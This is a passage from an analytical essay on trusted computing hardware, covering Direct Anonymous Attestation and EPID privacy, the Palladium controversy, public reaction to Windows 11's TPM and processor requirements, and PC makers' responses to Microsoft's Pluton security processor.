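- The bank checks that 2⁸ × 18³ leaves 16, which it does.

The 8 doesn't reveal the secret because the bank doesn't know the random 4 used to compute it. An impostor could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is easy with numbers this small but practically impossible with the sizes real systems use. DAA extends this method to prove that the issuer has certified the secret.

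DAA also needs a way to reject a TPM whose secret has leaked, so the TPM sends a pseudonym, which is a base number raised to the power of its secret. In the example, where the secret is 6, a base of 2 gives the pseudonym 18, and a base of 8 gives 13. If a thief extracts the secret and publishes it, the bank can calculate the matching pseudonym and block it.

How much privacy this leaves depends on who chooses the base. If the TPM picks a random base each time, its pseudonyms can't be used to link its visits. If the bank derives the base from its own name, it sees the same pseudonym at every visit, although a shop with a different base sees another one. The bank might want this to notice a pseudonym that appears suspiciously often, perhaps because many people are using one stolen secret. Camenisch conceded that DAA with a fixed base gives users less privacy than a Privacy CA that issues a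 new certificate for each transaction.

With either method, a website still receives the PC's internet address and whatever the attestation reveals about its software. Malicious software on the PC can also add an identifier to every message. DAA has also had flaws. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2012) found a privacy weakness in the original scheme that an eavesdropper could exploit, and proposed a fix. Later, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 commands for DAA. Few PC owners could have found these problems themselves, so in practice owners have to trust the designers.

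### The fight over Palladium

Microsoft unveiled Palladium in 2002 and later renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB). Programs would have run in a protected part of the PC that the rest of Windows couldn't read. They could have locked files to one program on one machine. A program could also have attested to a remote server that nobody had altered it. The plan required changes to the processor, chipset and graphics card, according to IT World Canada.

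The security researcher Ross Anderson thought that the project would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Anderson's *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) gives the original purpose as digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what people can do with music and films they have bought. But Anderson expected Microsoft to benefit most from customers finding it harder to leave. At the time, a law firm could switch from Microsoft Office to a rival by installing it, retraining staff and converting files. Once the firm held protected documents from a thousand clients, it might need permission from each of them to switch, and Microsoft could raise its prices.

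Anderson also feared censorship, because a court could order PCs to delete a document. Owners could turn the system off, but they might then lose access to their protected files and bank accounts. Anderson thought that this might be intolerable by 2008.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" and warned that PCs would obey media and software companies instead of their owners. Free operating systems might not run at all, he wrote, and an employee who received an illegal order might be unable to show it to a reporter. He called for organized opposition because he expected people deciding alone to give in, since they would need a compatible PC to read the documents others sent them.

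The most careful criticism came from Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003) accepts that the hardware had security benefits and rejects the common belief that it would stop existing programs from running. Schoen objected mainly to remote attestation. Some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would have let the banks detect this and lock those customers out.

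Schoen proposed a change called Owner Override, which would let an owner who was physically at the PC produce a false attestation showing whatever software the owner liked. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner didn't know about. Companies could still control what their employees ran, because the company would be the owner.

Schoen acknowledged that with Owner Override, online games couldn't use attestation to stop cheating, and nobody could safely send data to a computer whose owner they distrusted. Schoen thought this was acceptable because PCs had never made either possible. But attestation with Owner Override would be useless for export control, because a smuggler who owns a graphics card could make it produce a false statement too.

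### The designers' replies

Some of the designers answered that attestation was voluntary, since owners could refuse to provide it or turn the TPM off. Schoen replied that this choice means little if refusing attestation locks people out of services they need. The ACLU had raised the same problem about Intel's off-by-default serial number, but attestation made it more serious because owners couldn't fake the answer.

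David Safford of IBM Research defended the TPM in more detail in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He objected to critics treating the TPM, Palladium and DRM as one thing. He wrote that the TPM answered requests and could not control what the PC ran. Contrary to an earlier version of Anderson's document, it had no list of approved hardware or banned serial numbers. Its main purpose was to protect the owner's keys and files from malicious software. Owners could disable access to the endorsement key, and IBM had never recorded its chips' keys because no customer had asked it to.

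Safford was right about the chip IBM was selling. Anderson's 2003 version described the TPM as a passive component that stored measurements, and said the surrounding software, not the chip, performed the checks. But the critics mostly worried about what other companies would build on the TPM, and an accurate description of the chip couldn't settle that.

Safford thought DRM was stupid but argued that blaming the TPM for it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it. The comparison is weak because encryption mostly protects its user's secrets, whereas attestation can give a company power over somebody else's PC. Safford's better argument was that the TPM was poorly suited to DRM because it wasn't designed to withstand a physical attack by its owner. An export check on a graphics card would have to withstand such attacks.

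### What Microsoft shipped

At the WinHEC hardware conference in May 2003, Microsoft announced that NGSCB would be a major feature of the next Windows, code-named Longhorn (Bekker, 2003, *Palladium on Display at WinHEC*). Bill Gates said there that Microsoft expected NGSCB to be in all PCs eventually, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Looks to Future at WinHEC*.

A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* reported that Microsoft had dropped the project because its partners were unwilling to rewrite their programs. Microsoft denied this. A product manager said that NGSCB was "alive and kicking" but told eWEEK (*Microsoft*, 2004) that the company was reworking it so that existing programs could use it unchanged, as customers had asked.

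By 2005, Microsoft had postponed most of the plan. IT World Canada reported that Longhorn would support the TPM and include secure startup, which protects the data on a lost laptop. Secure startup became BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. This use of the TPM mostly serves the owner, who is usually the person who wants the data kept secret.

The protesters probably deserve only a little credit for this outcome. Their website urged people to write to TCPA members, but there is no sign that PC sales suffered. Microsoft had a reason to play down the criticism, but its changes fit its explanation. The 2004 rework made things easier for software companies and did not give owners the control Schoen wanted. As with the Pentium III serial number, the feature depended on other companies building on it, and too few wanted to.

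### The identifiers that few people noticed

Intel meanwhile developed an extension of DAA called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), and put it in chipsets from 2008 and in processors from 2011. In 2016, Intel said it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys. Each chip has its own private key, but a single public key can check signatures from a group of millions of chips. Unlike the original DAA, EPID can also block a chip using a signature the chip has made, even if nobody knows that chip's private key.

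Intel Insider, a program for streaming films, used EPID keys to show film companies that a PC had hardware protection against copying. This was close to the example Anderson had used in criticizing Palladium, in which Disney checks a PC before sending it a film, but it didn't lead to anything like the 1999 boycott.

Intel also put a readable identifier back in some processors. Its Xeon server chips have a Protected Processor Inventory Number, which is unique among processors of the same type. Linux can include it in reports of hardware errors, so the operator of a large data center can find the faulty processor. Unlike the Pentium III serial number, it is off by default, and only privileged software such as the operating system can read it. Software can also lock it until the next restart.

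TPMs in network equipment offer even less anonymity. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how routers, switches and firewalls can attest with certificates that contain their serial numbers. The method doesn't use a Privacy CA because it is meant for uses where the device doesn't need to hide its identity. Owners have little reason to object, since the administrator who checks the router normally works for the company that owns it.

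### Was it better privacy or low visibility?

Privacy design was probably not the main reason EPID attracted far less attention than the TPM. The TPM's design already provided for a Privacy CA in 2002, and owners could turn the chip off, but it still drew fierce criticism because critics were mainly worried about control. EPID offered similar anonymity and was even used for DRM.

A more obvious difference is publicity. Microsoft presented Palladium as a major change to the PC, while EPID arrived inside chips that people bought for other reasons. Most owners didn't need to install it or switch it on, and they had no reason to learn its name.

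Privacy design probably still made some difference. EPID gave websites no universal number to read, so it avoided the simplest complaint against the Pentium III. Intel's inventory number also has restrictions that would have answered much of the 1999 criticism. But that number is in servers, whose owners have less reason to worry about anonymity, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions mattered.

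The lack of consequences for owners was probably at least as important as either. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman wrote that TPMs were "not dangerous" because attempts to use them for DRM had failed. By 2022, his principles hadn't changed, but attestation had become more likely to shut people out, and he considered the threat real again. He cited TPM 2.0's support for remote attestation and the Android banking apps that wouldn't run on a modified system.

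The lack of protest isn't evidence of consent, because people can't object to a feature they have never heard of. The TPM stayed obscure to most home users until 2021, when Microsoft made it a requirement for Windows 11. Little-known features can also easily become widely known, as Microsoft found in 1999 when the public learned about the identifiers in Office documents.

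## Why did Windows 11's TPM requirement survive the complaints?

Microsoft kept the requirement because nearly every new PC already met it, and because home users had few other ways to keep getting security updates for Windows. The complaints did lead Microsoft to extend Windows 10 security updates, at little or no cost to home users, but it barely changed the hardware rules. The organized complaints were mostly about expense and waste, and the list of approved processors probably caused more of both than the TPM requirement did.

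### What did Microsoft require?

Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021. To run it, a PC needed TPM 2.0, support for Secure Boot (a firmware check that lets only signed software start the computer) and a processor on Microsoft's list. The list began with Intel's eighth generation and AMD's Ryzen 2000 series, which had started shipping about four years earlier, according to Dark Reading's *New CPU Baseline for Windows 11 Will Ensure Better Security, Microsoft Says*.

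Microsoft presented the TPM mainly as a way to protect PC users. With Windows Hello, people sign in with a PIN, face or fingerprint, and the TPM holds the secret that replaces their password. BitLocker stores its disk encryption keys in the TPM. The TPM can also tie website logins to one machine, so stolen logins don't work on another.

Attestation was a smaller part of the announcement. Microsoft's *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud* (2021) promoted it to businesses, which could check the state of an employee's PC before letting it open sensitive files. Home users could have a TPM for years without anyone requesting attestation from it.

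The security case was reasonable, but Microsoft's figures don't show how much the TPM contributed to it. *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) credited a combination of features, including Windows Hello, disk encryption and Secure Boot, with reducing malware by 60% on the devices Microsoft tested. Microsoft later cited a 67% fall in compromises at organizations that had dropped older sign-in methods. That is good evidence for better sign-in methods, but many of them don't require a TPM.

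### Did the TPM exclude older PCs?

The TPM requirement got most of the attention, but Windows 11's list of supported processors excluded more PCs. According to Microsoft, every processor on the list had a TPM built in. A PC without a TPM would therefore almost always have failed the processor check too, so dropping the TPM requirement alone would have made very few more PCs eligible.

Dropping the processor list would have made more difference than dropping the TPM requirement. Microsoft had required TPM 2.0 in new PC models since July 2016, but Intel's eighth-generation processors didn't arrive until the second half of 2017. Many PCs from the year in between had TPM 2.0 but a processor too old for the list.

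The TPM rule itself caused some trouble. Many PCs, especially home-built ones, came with the built-in TPM switched off, and their owners had to find an obscure firmware setting to turn it on, which was annoying but usually cost nothing.

Microsoft defended the processor list on grounds of reliability and security. Its *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements and the PC Health Check* (2021) reported that test machines below the requirements had 52% more crashes in the core of Windows, while machines that met them were 99.8% crash-free. Microsoft didn't explain what the second figure measured. If these crashes accounted for all of the remaining 0.2%, 52% more would be about 0.3%, and the machines below the requirements would still be 99.7% crash-free.

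The security argument for the list was that newer processors are better at running virtualization-based security, which keeps sensitive parts of Windows separate from the rest. Microsoft didn't require people to turn this protection on when they upgraded, but it wanted every Windows 11 PC to be able to run it. That makes sense as a long-term plan, but it did little to satisfy people with four-year-old PCs.

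Microsoft tested whether it could relax the list of supported processors. In August 2021 it added a few of Intel's seventh-generation processors. It added none of AMD's first-generation Ryzen chips, and said it had made that decision with AMD.

### The complaints of 2021

Microsoft made the early reaction worse with PC Health Check, its program for checking whether a PC could run Windows 11. It could report that a PC had failed without properly explaining why. Some owners needed to change a firmware setting, and others needed a new computer. Microsoft withdrew the program on June 28, a few days after the announcement, and released a clearer test version two months later.

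Microsoft also changed its guidance on how strict the TPM rule was. A gaming article first advised readers to put away their pitchforks, but its headline later became *Microsoft corrects its Windows 11 minimum PC requirements, and makes us sad*. Neowin, a technology news site, mentioned a backlash from many of its readers in *Microsoft details how security is at the forefront with Windows 11*. Neither article shows how many PC owners were unhappy.

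Workarounds for the check appeared quickly, and Microsoft tolerated some of them at first. Existing testers could keep installing test versions on PCs that failed the requirements, according to Neowin's *How to get Windows 11*. When the finished version came out in October 2021, Microsoft published its own workaround for the processor check, warning that such PCs might not get updates. It removed those instructions in early 2025, though unofficial tools continued to circulate.

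Bypassing Windows 11's TPM check is poor evidence of hostility to the TPM. People who do this want Windows 11 but have a PC that Microsoft won't accept. Someone who feared attestation would more likely stay on Windows 10 or turn the TPM off.

### How many PCs could not upgrade?

The best-known estimate is that 400 million PCs couldn't upgrade to Windows 11. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organization, calculated in 2023 that about 40% of PCs in use couldn't upgrade, and applied that share to 1 billion Windows 10 devices (Resource Recycling, 2023). The estimate includes PCs that failed any of the upgrade requirements, not only those that lacked a TPM. PIRG's campaign was still using it two years later, when people had presumably replaced some of the PCs.

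Some campaigners used a larger number that can't be right. Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organizations from Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Brazil, cited a company's blog when it told Microsoft that over 850 million active Windows 10 devices couldn't upgrade. Microsoft counted 1.4 billion active Windows devices in 2025, and the petition *Tell Microsoft* put Windows 10 at 46% of Windows users, which implies about 640 million Windows 10 devices in total, including those that could upgrade.

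Euroconsumers' own survey is more useful. Of the more than 12,000 members of its organizations in Belgium, Italy, Spain and Portugal who answered, 22% still ran Windows on a PC from 2017 or earlier, ranging from 18% in Belgium to 25% in Spain (Euroconsumers, 2025). The members aren't representative of their countries, and a PC's age is only a rough guide to whether it can be upgraded to Windows 11. If the same share held worldwide, it would amount to about 310 million PCs, somewhat below PIRG's figure but of the same order of magnitude.

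### Would all those PCs become waste?

In 404 Media's *The End of Windows 10 Support Is an E-Waste Disaster*, PIRG's Nathan Proctor said that 400 million computers were going to enter the waste stream. Every computer does eventually, so the e-waste argument depends on how many owners would discard a working PC early.

In the Euroconsumers survey, only 12% of people said they would replace a PC that no longer got updates even if they noticed little trouble. Around half would replace it if apps stopped working or the lack of updates caused severe problems, and about a third would keep using it. If owners of the 400 million PCs in PIRG's figure behaved the same way, they would promptly replace about 48 million. That would still be a lot of waste, though some of those PCs would go to new owners or run another operating system.

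The survey measured intentions, which people often don't act on. Euroconsumers also gave a good reason not to be reassured by the answers: people who keep an unprotected PC run a growing risk of being hacked. Refurbishers lose out too, because a used PC without security updates is harder to sell. I think the campaigners were right that the deadline would shorten the lives of many PCs, but they often presented 400 million as a forecast of the immediate waste when it is an upper limit.

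### What did the campaigns win?

PIRG delivered 20,000 petition signatures to Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft later offered to sell Windows 10 updates beyond the October 2025 deadline, and PIRG claimed this as a victory in a 2024 email to supporters. The petition may have helped, but Microsoft had already sold a similar extension to businesses that used Windows 7. The Windows 10 offer was the first open to home users.

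Home users could get a year of Windows 10 security updates by paying $30, spending 1,000 Microsoft loyalty points, or using Windows Backup to copy their settings to Microsoft's servers, according to Microsoft's *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025). Businesses had to pay $61 per PC for the first year. That price doubles each year, according to TechSpot's *Windows 10 users in Europe will receive extended security updates for free*, so three years would cost $427 per PC.

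Euroconsumers had more success because it could point to European law. Its *demand to cease and desist non-compliant practices regarding Windows 10 end-of-life policy* (2025), sent in July, argued that European rules on digital products entitle consumers to security updates for as long as they can reasonably expect them, and that this period hadn't ended for ten-year-old Windows 10. It also argued that the Digital Markets Act, which restricts very large technology companies, didn't allow Microsoft to make updates conditional on using its backup service or loyalty program.

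In September, Microsoft gave way on the second argument. It offered people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) a free year of security updates without either condition. Owners still had to sign in with a Microsoft account, and updates would stop if the account was inactive for more than 60 days, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft offers free Windows 10 security updates in Europe for 1 year*. Microsoft told Engadget, in *Microsoft pressured to extend free Windows 10 security updates*, that the change met "local expectations." The threat of regulation is a likely cause, given the timing and the offer's restriction to Europe.

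Euroconsumers welcomed this but wanted more. In its *Response to Microsoft's Letter* (2025), it pointed out that support for Windows 10 was ending only four years after Windows 11 came out, whereas support for Windows XP had lasted seven years after its successor's release. Microsoft did support Windows 10 for ten years in total, about as long as Windows 7. But a buyer cares about how long support lasts after the purchase, and somebody who bought a new PC in 2017 got about eight years.

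Repair campaigners had broader aims. PIRG sent Microsoft a letter with 590 signatories, including 382 repair businesses and nonprofits, according to R2R Europe's *Urgent Action Needed to End Software Obsolescence* (2025). R2R Europe, a right-to-repair coalition, asked the European Commission to require at least 15 years of software updates for laptops.

Lawrence Klein, a Californian who owned Windows 10 laptops, also complained of forced replacement when he sued Microsoft in San Diego in August 2025. He alleged that the company was ending support to push people into buying PCs designed for its AI software, and asked the court to make Microsoft continue free updates until far fewer people used Windows 10.

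In June 2026, Microsoft extended the home program by a year, to October 12, 2027. A memory shortage was pushing up PC prices at the time (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). Higher prices made it harder to tell people to buy a new PC, and may have mattered as much as the campaigns. Some people still on Windows 10 immediately asked for support beyond 2027 (Okemwa, 2026, *Windows 10 support extended to 2027 for free*).

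### Did people move to Windows 11?

Users moved to Windows 11 slowly at first. Windows 10 had 67.95% of Windows desktop use at the end of 2022 and 67.42% a year later, according to TechSpot's *Windows 10 holds strong*. Windows 11's share grew by about 10 percentage points in that year, but most of that gain came from versions older than Windows 10.

Both figures come from StatCounter, a company that counts visits to websites carrying its code. I took its more recent figures from five reports: DoNews' *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首* (2026) and its earlier *Windows 10市场份额回升至28.1%，Win11微降至69.92%* (2026); 3DTested's *Windows 11 continues gaining traction, nears 75% market share*; and the German site WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026) and *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). I calculated the Windows 10 figures for July 2025 and May 2026, and both figures for August, from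 the changes given in these reports.

| Period | Windows 11 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 53.5% | 42.9% |
| Late 2025, after support ended on October 14 | Just over 50% | About 45% |
| Early 2026 | 72.8% | 26.3% |
| May 2026 | 71.8% | 26.2% |
| June 2026 | 69.9% | 28.1% |
| July 2026 | 68.9% | 29.8% |
| August 2026 | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 71.5% | 27.8% |
| October 2026 | 74.2% | 25.2% |

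The jump in early 2026 is hard to believe. Twenty-two percentage points of 1.4 billion devices is about 310 million PCs, more than the whole industry sells in a year. Some people upgraded PCs they already had, but probably not that many so suddenly. StatCounter counts page views, so its shares can shift when the mix of websites or visitors changes, even if nobody installs anything.

Windows 11 reached a billion users after 1,576 days, compared with 1,706 for Windows 10, according to TweakPC's *Windows 11 knackt die Milliarde und bleibt trotzdem eines der unbeliebtesten Windows*. That puts the milestone in late January 2026. A billion is about 71% of 1.4 billion, so StatCounter's figure for early 2026 was probably close and its figure for late 2025 was probably too low. This is only a rough check, because users and devices aren't quite the same thing.

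Hale (2026), in *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs*, reported in July that 16.9% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10, well below StatCounter's figure of almost 30% at the time. The two figures presumably cover different groups of PCs. Among gamers, Windows 11's share passed 70% in the June 2026 survey by Steam, the largest PC games store, according to Hales (2026), in *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam*. The survey is voluntary and covers only Steam's customers.

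The free extension probably doesn't explain Windows 10's small recovery in the summer, because Microsoft announced it on June 25 and Windows 10's share was already higher in June than in May. WinFuture noted that earlier StatCounter figures had sometimes moved because of a dramatic jump on one continent, so the recovery may not have been real. The rise of Windows 11 in September and October is more convincing because it happened in every region.

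The causes of that rise are less clear. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributed it mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. This fits businesses, whose price for updates was about to double, but home users could still get updates for free. WinFuture suggested that improvements to Windows 11 might have attracted people. It also reported that PC sales in the third quarter were over 20% lower than a year before, so many people who switched were probably upgrading PCs that already met the requirements.

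Few of the people who avoided Windows 11 seem to have switched to Linux, the main free alternative to Windows. PurePC's *Windows 11 wciąż liderem* (2026) described Linux and macOS as far behind Windows in October 2026. Linux's share fell slightly in Steam's June survey, eight months after support for Windows 10 ended. Some people did switch, but too few to put much pressure on Microsoft.

### What were people objecting to?

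The complaints were about different things, and most of them had little to do with what a TPM does.

| Complaint | Who made it | What Microsoft did | Would dropping only the TPM rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are confusing | PC owners in 2021 | Replaced the compatibility program | Partly |
| A working PC can't upgrade | Euroconsumers, PIRG | Approved a few more Intel processors | Rarely |
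| Windows 10 updates end too soon or cost money | Euroconsumers, PIRG | Added two years, with free options | No |
| Discarded PCs cause waste | PIRG, R2R Europe | Same extension | Rarely |
| Free updates depend on other Microsoft services | Euroconsumers | Dropped most of the conditions in Europe | No |
| Others could identify or control the PC | Free software campaigners such as Stallman | Made no specific concession | Yes |

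The organized campaigns support the claim that people objected mainly to cost and waste. Euroconsumers' legal demand covers security, prices, competition law, second-hand sales and the environment, but never mentions the TPM or identification. The petition to Microsoft asks for free updates. Neither campaign asked Microsoft to remove anything from the hardware, and free updates until 2035 would probably have satisfied most of their supporters.

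This doesn't show what ordinary owners thought. Consumer and repair groups exist to campaign about prices and waste, so they would naturally raise those subjects first. The published results of Euroconsumers' survey cover what people would do with an old PC, not their opinions of the TPM. A fair test would be to ask a representative sample of owners for their objections before suggesting any, then sort the answers. Without such a test, the claim is well supported for the campaigns but only plausible for everyone else.

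People other than Stallman also objected to identification and control. A reader who commented on Tom's Hardware's *Windows 10 extended support is now free, but only in Europe* would have refused the free updates because they required a Microsoft account. That reader objected to being identified through an account, which is easier to notice than a chip because people have to sign in to it.

Attestation had so far caused home users almost no trouble, which may explain why relatively few people complained about it. Some games later began to require a TPM, but in 2021 the requirement hurt most owners only if their PC lacked one. The Windows 11 dispute is therefore good evidence of how people react when a security requirement makes their hardware obsolete, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to hardware that reported on them.

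### Why could Microsoft hold firm?

The requirement cost PC makers very little. Microsoft had required them to ship PCs with Secure Boot turned on since 2013, and TPM 2.0 had been standard in new models for five years when Microsoft announced Windows 11. PC makers also stood to gain if people replaced their old machines, so they had no obvious reason to side with the complainers. In 1999, by contrast, a PC maker could please worried customers by switching off the serial number in Intel's processors.

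Windows 10 users also had more than four years between the announcement and the end of support, so nobody had to decide immediately. A processor that was four years old in 2021 was eight years old by the deadline, and many owners had replaced their PC by then for other reasons, so fewer people had something to lose at any one time. The delay also helps explain why the largest campaigns focused on the end of support rather than the original announcement.

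Microsoft had leverage because it controlled Windows 10's security updates. It never had to disable a PC, because an operating system without those updates becomes riskier every month. It could also adjust the pressure to upgrade by changing the price of extended updates or the deadline. Offering free extensions removed the campaigners' most urgent argument and cost Microsoft relatively little, because it was already making the same updates for paying businesses.

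Unhappy customers also had no easy alternative to Windows. Moving to Linux meant learning a new system and giving up some programs and games, and moving to macOS meant buying a new computer, which many complainers were trying to avoid. The easiest way to refuse was to stay on Windows 10, but those users remained Microsoft's customers, and most would probably get a TPM with their next PC.

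## Why did PC makers resist Microsoft Pluton, and what became of it?

The PC makers that resisted Pluton in 2022 were satisfied with the TPMs they already had, and few customers were asking for anything else. Free software users objected more strongly, but the makers didn't mention those objections when they explained their decisions. The refusals faded after Microsoft made Pluton a condition of its Copilot+ label for AI laptops in 2024. By late 2026, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were all selling processors with Pluton.

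### What did Pluton add to a TPM?

Pluton protects against a physical attack on PCs whose TPM is a separate chip. When a laptop with BitLocker disk encryption starts, the TPM sends the disk key to the processor along wires on the motherboard. If the owner hasn't set a startup PIN, a thief who steals the laptop can turn it on, attach a probe to those wires and record the key. Microsoft cited attacks on this connection when it announced Pluton with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm in November 2020.

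Pluton has no such wires to probe because it is part of the same chip as the main processor. It has its own small processor core and memory, and ordinary programs can only send it requests through a narrow interface. Microsoft first used the design in the Xbox One console in 2013 and later in Azure Sphere, its system for securing internet-connected devices. A console has to be secure against its own owner, who may want to run copied games. Safford had pointed out in 2002 that the original TPM wasn't built for that.

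Intel and AMD processors could already run a TPM in firmware, the software stored in the hardware itself, so moving the TPM into the processor was not new. A firmware TPM also leaves no outside connection to tap, according to heise online's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core*.

The bigger change was that Microsoft writes Pluton's firmware itself and delivers it through Windows Update. PC owners had been getting security firmware from several companies, which made updates hard to manage. When the PC starts, Pluton loads a copy of its firmware from storage on the motherboard, and Windows can then supply a newer one. Pluton rejects old versions, so an attacker can't bring back a flaw that Microsoft has fixed.

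Pluton makes PC owners more dependent on Microsoft. If a company checks its employees' PCs with Microsoft's Intune service and Pluton is the TPM, Microsoft writes the operating system, the firmware that signs the attestation and the service that checks it. Microsoft presents this as more reliable, and it may well be, but a mistake by Microsoft could now affect all three.

### What did each company do in 2022?

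Lenovo announced the first PCs with Pluton, the ThinkPad Z13 and Z16, in January 2022, according to ITPro's *What is the Microsoft Pluton security processor?*. It then told The Register that Pluton would be off by default on these and five other ThinkPad models with AMD processors, and that customers could turn it on. The statement, which Thurrott's *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft's Pluton Processor by Default* quotes, gives no reason for the decision.

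Linux may have been one reason Lenovo did not make Pluton the default TPM. ThinkPads are popular with Linux users, and Microsoft had said that using Pluton with Linux was "currently an unsupported scenario." With Pluton as the default, those users might have had no working TPM. This is a guess, and Lenovo may instead have preferred a TPM it already knew.

Lenovo also sold the ThinkPad X13s, which has a Qualcomm processor. Microsoft's *MWC 2022* (2022) promoted it as the first Arm-based Windows PC to use Pluton. Press reports differ on whether Lenovo left Pluton enabled.

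In March, Dell declined to use Pluton in its business PCs. In CRN's *Microsoft Pluton Is Getting Hammered By Intel vPro*, Dell said that Pluton didn't fit its approach to hardware security in those machines, and that it would keep comparing Pluton with existing TPMs. ITPro reported that Dell had definitely ruled out Pluton, which is a stronger claim than Dell made.

Certification may have contributed to Dell's decision. Many government customers require security hardware that meets a US standard called FIPS 140. OnMSFT reported that Dell's business PCs mostly used Intel processors, whose built-in TPM helped them meet it. By May 2022, Microsoft had only submitted the AMD version of Pluton for certification. Almost three years later, *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor* (Sakib, 2025) described the certificate as recent. Dell mentioned its "most secure commercial PC requirements"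 but didn't specify them.

Acer took the opposite approach and in May launched the TravelMate P4 and TravelMate Spin P4, AMD-based business laptops that were the first PCs to ship with Pluton enabled. Microsoft's *Acer Pluton-powered TravelMate devices are here* (2022) lists protection for stolen laptops and easier security updates as the reasons. Microsoft cited a finding that a laptop has a 1 in 10 chance of being stolen during its lifetime. This exaggerates the need for Pluton, because most thieves presumably want to sell the laptop, not probe its motherboard. These were also Microsoft's arguments, and Acer may have had its own commercial reasons.

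HP and Asus didn't tell CRN whether they would support Pluton.

### Was Intel's vPro the reason?

vPro is Intel's package of security and remote management features for business PCs. CRN reported that PC makers were ignoring Pluton because they already had vPro. Windows Central's *Why Dell and Lenovo aren't using Microsoft Pluton for security* added that a PC couldn't use both.

The explanation is partly right, but Pluton's closest equivalent in Intel's range was Platform Trust Technology (PTT), not vPro. PTT is a TPM that runs in firmware inside the processor. Intel said it had offered equivalent security for nine years. PTT differed from Pluton in that Microsoft didn't control its updates, but it could do what Windows 11 needed a TPM to do.

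Intel left Pluton out of its 12th-generation processors, the main ones for new PCs in 2022. PC makers that used those processors couldn't offer Pluton, so Dell's refusal was largely Intel's decision. Intel also had a commercial reason to prefer its own vPro technology, which helps it sell business processors.

The claim that vPro and Pluton can't work together was true in practice only because no Intel processor had Pluton yet. Intel later sold vPro versions of its Core Ultra 200V series, which Microsoft lists as having Pluton.

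vPro also can't explain why Lenovo turned Pluton off in ThinkPads with AMD processors, since AMD's chips don't have vPro. Low demand is a better explanation for those. Joshua Boyd, who runs a computer reseller in Nashville, told CRN that most clients had never heard of Pluton. Another reseller thought the idea made sense but that PC makers hadn't taken it up.

Microsoft could point to some demand for hardware security. Its *CES 2022 chip to cloud security* (2022) cites a survey in which 80% of security decision makers thought that protection against new threats required modern hardware as well as software. But someone could agree with that and be happy with an ordinary TPM. The two resellers aren't a representative sample, but they were talking about Pluton itself.

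### What did critics fear?

Public criticism began when Lenovo announced its laptops with Pluton, and came mostly from people who used or wrote free software. They feared that Pluton would stop PCs from running Linux, let Microsoft control PCs remotely, and enforce copy restrictions. Techrights (2022), a free software campaign site, recommended open standards as a defense against lock-in to one company. One reader of OSnews, a site about operating systems, wanted regulators to consider banning the sale of Pluton, and another planned to keep using old ThinkPads.

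Matthew Garrett, a developer who had helped make Secure Boot work with Linux, looked into the technical claims and in January 2022 called the fears about Linux "understandable but misplaced," while complaining that Microsoft had published little technical detail. That December, Garrett tested a ThinkPad Z13 and published the results under the name mjg59. *Quick update on Pluton and Linux* (mjg59, 2022) describes the tests, which are the best evidence on most of these questions.

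Pluton didn't block Linux on the Z13. It was off by default, and the operating system couldn't see it when it was off. Garrett couldn't completely rule out a hidden way to turn it back on, but found no sign of one in Windows. With Pluton on, Linux's existing TPM driver didn't work, because Pluton used a method of starting commands that the published standard didn't include. Garrett worked out the method from Microsoft's Windows drivers and wrote a patch for Linux. Microsoft had promised in May that Linux would be able to use Pluton like any other TPM, but the patch came from outside the company.

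**Could Microsoft control a PC through it?** Sakib, who works at Microsoft, says Pluton can't control what the main processor runs. Garrett's findings are consistent with this. Pluton has a second function besides the TPM, which Garrett couldn't fully identify, but it only responded to commands from the operating system.

How Pluton gets its updates is more disputed. heise online inferred that Pluton must be able to contact Microsoft's servers itself, because it can update its firmware before Windows starts. Garrett concluded from Microsoft's documentation that the operating system has to supply new firmware, so Linux users can decline it. Garrett is probably right, since Microsoft says the firmware loaded before Windows starts comes from storage on the motherboard.

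This reply applies less to Windows users, who normally get the firmware automatically. But Microsoft can already change almost anything on their PCs through Windows Update, so Pluton gives it little extra power over them. Another OSnews reader feared that Microsoft would extract encryption keys for governments. Microsoft says Pluton can keep keys secret even from its own firmware. For many home users, the recovery key that Windows saves to their Microsoft account is a much easier way into an encrypted disk.

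Whether Pluton would enforce copy restrictions depends on how film companies and software makers choose to use it, so technical tests can't settle the question. An OSnews reader guessed that copy protection would be its main use in practice. In the newsletter Pluralistic (2022), Cory Doctorow raised an older worry, that remote attestation requires computers that can override their owners. Ordinary TPMs and Intel's EPID keys created that risk long before Pluton did.

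Critics still had reason to be suspicious. heise online reported in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't published complete documentation for Pluton, whereas a TPM does only what a public standard specifies. Garrett concluded only that Pluton in its "current form" did not threaten free software, and Microsoft can change Pluton with an update.

### The Secure Boot dispute on the same laptops

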